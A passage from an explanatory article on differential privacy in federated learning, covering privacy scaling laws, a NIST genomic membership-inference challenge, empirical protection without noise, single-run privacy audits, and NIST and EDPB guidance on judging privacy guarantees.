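A small federation can use a larger one's data. *Population Expansion for Training Language Models with Private Federated Learning* (Koga, Song and colleagues, 2023) considers a voice assistant in a language with few speakers. Few phones hold transcribed speech, but many more hold typed messages. Simply mixing the two sources lets the typed text dominate.

The team weighted each typed sequence by how much its words resembled speech. Estimating word frequencies for the weights used 0.8 of the total ε of 2. The model trained on the weighted text for 1,000 rounds and then on speech for another 1,000.

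Perplexity, the measure used here, falls as a model assigns higher probabilities to the right words. In a simulation with ten times as many users of typed text as of speech, mixing the sources gave a perplexity of 303, and the weighted method gave 203. Training on speech alone gave 320 with a cohort of 500 and 241 with a cohort of 5,000, but a real service with so few speakers would take far too long to find 5,000 suitable phones. When the target was news discussions and the extra data came from stock-market forums, the weighted method gave 348, which was 13% better than mixing but only 3% better than training on news alone with the large cohort.

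### How far extra computation goes

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how far more computation can improve accuracy. They trained networks with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to predict the best way to allocate a given amount of computing power.

The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. Ordinary training works well with about 20 tokens per parameter, but private training with an ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000. Developers who copy non-private settings therefore waste most of their computation, and McKenna and colleagues estimate that better settings reduce the computation needed by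 a factor of 5 to 100.

More computation barely reduces the loss beyond a certain point. With 100 million people and ε = 1, that point is around 10²⁰ operations and a model with 114 million parameters. The limit comes from the noise multiplier z, which depends on the batch size, the number of people in one training step. While the batch is a tiny share of the population, z hardly has to rise as the batch grows, so doubling the batch almost halves the noise in the average. Once the batch is a larger share, each person appears so often that z has to rise in proportion to the batch size, and adding more people to each step no longer reduces the noise in the average.

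Larger batches reduce the noise substantially only up to a turning point, which grows roughly as N√(ε/T) for N people and T steps. For 100 million people, ε = 1 and 16,000 steps, that is about 800,000 people per step. VaultGemma trained on about 12.7 billion sequences, so its turning point was near 57 million, over 100 times its actual batch. By this rough estimate, a larger batch could have reduced its noise much further.

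Before the turning point, the noise multiplier z cannot fall to zero either. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, studied training that shuffles the records and uses each one once, in M batches. If z is below 1/√(2 ln M), an attacker who sees every noisy step can detect a given record far better than by guessing. With 1,000 batches the threshold is 0.27, and below it the attacker can keep both false positives and false negatives to about 28%. With a million batches the threshold is still 0.19. In their experiments, noise at this level markedly reduced accuracy. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, but only if there are enough records to fill them.

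McMahan and colleagues' claim therefore holds until the turning point. After that, stronger privacy reduces accuracy unless more people join. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well from scratch, even with a loose privacy guarantee (ε of about 10), would take 10²³ operations and data from about a billion people, roughly 60 times the number of phones available for Gboard's Brazilian model.

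## How much noise is enough: evidence from attacks

Many developers cannot use a small ε because they lack the millions of people needed to make the noise tolerable. They choose a larger ε and hope that real attackers, who know much less than the attacker assumed in the proof, will still fail. To test this, NIST (2025) invited the public to attack models that clients had trained on genetic data with different amounts of noise, in a setting where nobody could trust the central server.

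### Four clients and 73 soybean plants

Four clients each trained a small neural network to predict which of four colours a soybean plant's seed coat would be, using 125,767 gene variants. They trained one version without noise, one with ε = 200 and one with ε = 10, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and one plant as the unit of privacy. Each client held between about 50 and 200 plants. With hundreds of variants for every plant, a network can easily memorise its training data.

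The attackers received 73 plants and had to work out which client, if any, had trained on each one. The method that did best against the networks without noise and those with ε = 200 came from de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*. The attacker is a server that colludes with one client. It can submit a plant's genes to any client's network but sees only the probabilities that the network gives the four colours. The attack has four steps:

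1. The server trains seven standard classifiers to recognise members from those probabilities. For examples, it has some plants that no client used and some that clients may have used. The second set is unreliable: for the colluding client, only 13 of its 23 plants were members.
2. It runs all seven classifiers on a plant and adds the network's loss on that plant, which gives eight numbers.
3. It trains one more classifier to combine the eight numbers into a single score, using the colluding client's plants, whose membership it knows.
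4. It adjusts this last classifier to each of the other clients, then assigns the plant to the client with the highest score, or to none if no score stands out.

| | No DP | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants assigned correctly, out of 73 | 39 (53%) | 28 (38%) | 18 (25%) |
| Members found with at most 1% false positives, out of 13 | 6 (46%) | 4 (31%) | 0 |
| Colour predicted correctly in simulated federated training | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

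Random guessing would assign about 26% of the plants correctly, so the attack on the ε = 10 networks was no better than chance. But those networks had little worth protecting. The last row comes from a separate simulation in which four clients trained together for 50 rounds, each making 1, 5 or 20 passes over its own data per round. At ε = 10, the shared model never learned the task reliably, and guessing the colour would have been right about 25% of the time. The defender could not get a model that was both useful and private.

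The test with few false positives covers only the colluding client's 13 members and 103 outsiders, so each member found moves the detection rate by nearly eight percentage points. An attack that detects 20% of members at ε = 10 would still find none of the 13 about once in 18 tries. The attacker queried each client's own network, whereas a federation would normally release the combined model, in which the other clients' data dilutes each plant's influence. The clients also trained for 100 passes over their data, which encourages memorisation. The simulation, on the other hand, divided the plants evenly among the clients, which makes learning easier than it would be in practice.

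### What the organisers found

The organisers drew a harsher conclusion. In NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), Christine Task of Knexus Research reported that the networks with ε = 10, ε = 200 and no noise resisted the most successful membership attacks about equally well. The best attack on the most vulnerable client succeeded 80% of the time. As the organisers lowered ε, the noise ruined the networks' predictions before it gave any privacy, and membership attacks still worked long after that.

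De Carvalho Bertoli's figures fall steadily as the noise grows, but they are one method's average over all the clients. The organisers' 80% is the result of the best method against the most exposed client. It is the better test of differential privacy, which is meant to protect everybody, including the person who is easiest to identify.

Reconstructing a record was much harder than recognising one. Most of anyone's genome matches a public reference, so an attacker learns nothing by recovering those parts. The organisers therefore scored attackers on about 30 variants that differ a lot between individuals and can together identify more than 80% of them. On the soybean data, attackers recovered fewer than 10% of these variants, with or without noise. A second task used dog genomes as a stand-in for human ones. The AI model Claude and a team at the research organisation MITRE separately reached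 up to 40% on this task by accounting for how the clients had encoded the genes. Attackers who tried to tell whether an update included any hounds did no better than chance.

Task attributes much of the trouble to the encoding. The clients wrote each variant as four yes-or-no columns, which quadrupled the size of the data without adding information. Differential privacy works best with many individuals and few columns, but genetic data has few individuals and many columns. NIST therefore recommends using public knowledge about genomes to shrink the data before training, so that a model can tolerate more noise, and reach a smaller ε, without losing accuracy.

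### Does a large ε protect anyone?

"Large" covers very different cases. The table gives the most members an attacker could detect at a 1% false-positive rate, assuming the total noise acts like a single draw of Gaussian noise and δ is 10⁻⁵. Training on random batches changes the figures somewhat.

| ε | Detection limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 200 | Practically 100% |

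To reach 70% accuracy on the clients' training data, the organisers needed an ε of at least 5 on the simplest soybean tasks and at least 20 on the dog data. An ε of 5 or 10 still limits how well any attacker can do. The dispute is over models with an ε of 20, 200 or more, for which the proof guarantees almost no protection.

The argument in favour of such models runs as follows.

1. *The proof assumes an attacker that nobody will meet.* That attacker knows everyone else's data and sees every noisy update. Somebody who types on a finished keyboard is nothing like this. A hospital that joins every round is closer, because it watches the model develop and knows its own share. The premise is therefore stronger for phones than for small federations.

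2. *Weak noise stops known attacks.* Training with differential privacy stopped Carlini and others from extracting social security numbers from language models, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit points out. In Android's Smart Text Selection, noise with an ε in the hundreds more than halved a measure of memorisation. The genomics exercise is evidence on the other side. The likely reason is the amount of data, since one person's text is a tiny part of what millions of phones contribute, while one plant may be a fiftieth of a client's data.

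3. *Weak noise is therefore better than none.* This follows wherever the second premise holds, but it is only a comparison between two models, not a promise to the people in the data.

The critics start from the limits of testing.

1. *A failed attack is evidence only about that attack.* The soybean data shows how misleading one test can be. De Carvalho Bertoli also tried a simpler attack, a variant of a well-known method called LiRA, which judges membership by the loss alone. With at most 1% false positives, it found 12 of the 13 members when there was no noise and none at ε = 200. Anyone who had run only this test would have called ε = 200 safe, yet the combined attack found four members in the same networks.

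2. *Attacks improve, and nobody can recall a released model.* Attacks that follow a record through training have already overtaken many defences, as Bai and colleagues found. Expertise is also becoming less of an obstacle. One entrant in the NIST exercise built a highly successful attack with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model from 2024, and much more capable models are available now.

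3. *So only the proven bound counts.* Both premises are sound, but this conclusion goes too far. At ε = 200 the bound permits nearly everything, and so does training with no noise at all. A developer who rejects weak noise as worthless and then releases the model without any has not made anybody safer.

Weak noise is worth adding if it reduces accuracy only slightly, but developers should not describe the result as a privacy guarantee. People disagree most when developers do, because readers cannot tell from the phrase "trained with differential privacy" whether ε is 1 or 200.

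### Relying on tests without any noise

*FPLIER* (Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues, 2026) adds no noise. Its method lets several institutions find common patterns of gene activity in tissue samples without pooling the samples. With secure aggregation, the server sees only sums over all the institutions. The most revealing of these is a table of how the activity of each pair of genes varies together across all the samples.

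The server can use this table to recognise members. Suppose there are two samples, each with measurements of three genes, so each sample is a point in three-dimensional space. The two points and the origin define a plane, which the server can calculate from the table. Both samples lie exactly in that plane, while a sample from somebody else almost certainly does not. With three or more varied samples, the samples span the whole space and every candidate fits equally well. Leakage therefore depends on whether there are fewer samples than genes.

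The team simulated two consortia with real gene data. In one, four clients had 937 training samples between them and measured 6,574 genes, and the attack was almost perfect. Adding a fifth of a large public collection raised the total to 7,416 samples and lowered the attack's AUC to about 0.5, equivalent to random guessing. In the other consortium, which studied kidney cancer, the clients measured 18,113 genes. Adding the entire public collection brought their total to only 10,211 samples, and the attack stayed highly effective. When they kept only the 2,000 most variable genes, adding 15% of the public data solved this.

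Attacks on the finished model were weaker but less predictable. For two of the four clients in the first consortium, the attack AUC barely fell as the public data grew. The team therefore lets every client hold out a tenth of its samples and check whether the finished model fits the training samples better than the held-out ones. A client that finds too large a difference can block the release.

Malpetti and colleagues describe this protection as empirical rather than formal and leave differential privacy to future work. It depends partly on the server not knowing which public samples each client used, because the server could otherwise subtract them from the table and attack what was left. An attacker who knew everyone's samples but one could isolate the last person in the same way, and differential privacy is designed to withstand this attacker. The choice is still understandable, because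 for a group as small as Faes and colleagues' few hundred donors, where the noise hid the patterns, a model tested against attacks may be the best available. The test has to be repeated for every new consortium, though, because the result depends on the data.

### Auditing with planted data

An audit turns an attack into a measurement of ε by running the limit on membership inference backwards. If an attack does better than some value of ε allows, the real ε must be higher:

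ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

In the soybean test, the combined attack found 4 of 13 members at ε = 200 and wrongly named one of 103 outsiders. The ratio of the two rates is about 32, so the estimate is ε ≥ 3.5. With only 103 outsiders, an auditor cannot measure a false-positive rate below about 1%, so even a perfect attack cannot show a large ε. The best attack on the networks without noise found 12 of the 13 members, which gives only ε ≥ 4.6, although their true ε is infinite. The low estimate at ε = 200 is therefore not evidence that the networks were more private than claimed. The estimates are also rough, because one more false positive would change them noticeably.

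Auditors can improve on this by choosing the test data themselves. They plant artificial records, or artificial clients, that are as easy to detect as the rules allow. If the attack then fails, the noise is a more likely reason than an unlucky choice of target. The obvious procedure is to train the model many times with a planted client and many times without it, and see how often an attacker can tell the difference. Showing that ε is at least 10 this way requires measuring false-positive rates of about one in 22,000, which takes tens of thousands of training runs, and a single run for a keyboard model takes weeks.

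Galen Andrew and colleagues at Google and elsewhere solved this for federated learning in 2023 with a method that needs a single run, the same one that produces the model. It works like this:

1. The auditor adds perhaps a thousand planted clients to the population. Each sends an update that points in its own random direction and is as long as the clip norm C allows.
2. Training proceeds as usual, with clipping and noise.
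3. The auditor measures how far the result has moved in each planted direction.
4. The auditor compares these movements with those expected for random directions that nobody planted.

The method works because a network has so many parameters. Two random directions in a space of 2.4 million dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so a thousand planted clients hardly interfere with one another or with real updates, and each is in effect a separate experiment. In a single round with noise multiplier z, a planted client moves the sum by C in its own direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of zC. The cases with and without the client are therefore 1/z standard deviations apart, which is exactly the separation that the proof allows. With a thousand planted clients, the auditor can estimate this separation to within about 0.03 standard deviations.

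The auditor then converts the separation to ε by assuming that the measurements follow a bell curve, so the result is an estimate, not a proven minimum. Andrew's team found that the estimate can be far lower for an attacker who sees only the final model than for one who sees every round, and far lower than the proven ε. Defenders of large ε can fairly cite this, but it shows only how poorly one particular measurement detected the planted clients, and a cleverer use of the final model might detect more of them.

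Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski published a method for planted records in the same year. The auditor flips a coin for each record to decide whether it goes into the training data, trains once, and then guesses which records were included, skipping any that are uncertain. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess has at most an e/(1 + e), or 73%, chance of being right. An auditor who got 90 of 100 guesses right would have good grounds to reject the claim that ε = 1 and δ = 0. The method doesn't assume a bell curve, though it usually gives a lower figure for ε.

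Audits are most valuable for finding mistakes. If a program fails to add noise, or adds it after somebody has copied the sum, it would still report its theoretical ρ, but an audit with planted clients would reveal the error. NIST planned to publish its genomics testbed, including the data and the tools for measuring membership attacks, so that others could run such checks on their own models.

### Judging a published guarantee

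NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), finished in March 2025, are for buyers and managers who cannot run an audit. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. No value of ε supports such an absolute promise. The guidelines include flow charts, interactive tools and sample code that show how different noise levels affect privacy and accuracy.

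In a 2023 draft, Near and Darais arrange the questions to ask about a guarantee in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common mistakes as privacy hazards. The questions cover ε, δ, the unit of privacy, how the software generates its noise, and who can access the raw data. Near and Darais compare writing differentially private software to writing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommend existing libraries. They also warn that a breach of the raw data would completely nullify the guarantee. For example, noise in a hospital's model does not protect patients whose records are stolen from the hospital's server.

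The draft presents the guidelines as a first step towards a standard that would set acceptable settings and allow independent bodies to certify products. Gary Howarth, who worked on them at NIST, said of the final version, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." Two models support his view. Google's production model for English has an ε of about 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, with a guarantee that covers whole phones, and works well for millions of users. By contrast, ε = 10 ruined the soybean model, even though the guarantee covered only single plants. A universal limit of ε = 10 would have allowed both models without showing the soybean clients whether theirs would work.

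### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a company can share an anonymous model without the duties that apply to people's records. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national privacy regulators, takes the view in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is insignificantly likely that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident.

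Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time and technology available. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only employees can reach. The EDPB's opinion lists differential privacy among the techniques that may reduce the risk, and also covers the choice of training data, code reviews and resistance to attack. The EDPB agrees with the critics that successful tests are evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the developer tested. It also wants documents that show theoretical resistance and the ratio of training data to parameters, which is similar to the ratio that governed leakage in FPLIER. A developer who cannot show effective measures may have broken the GDPR's accountability rule, regardless of how much the model leaks.

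The opinion sets no value for ε and no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Differential privacy suits the opinion's test in one respect, because both protect every individual, not just the average one. The case for a model with a detection limit of 5% at a 1% false-positive rate is strong, although a regulator could still ask whether 5% is insignificant for a cancer register. The case for a model with ε = 200 would have to rest on its test results, and the soybean networks did badly at that setting, where the combined attack found 4 of the 13 members.

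The unit of privacy can also determine whether a guarantee is sufficient, because the law protects people rather than records. A hospital that reports a small ε per record has not shown that the risk is insignificant for a patient with 32 records.
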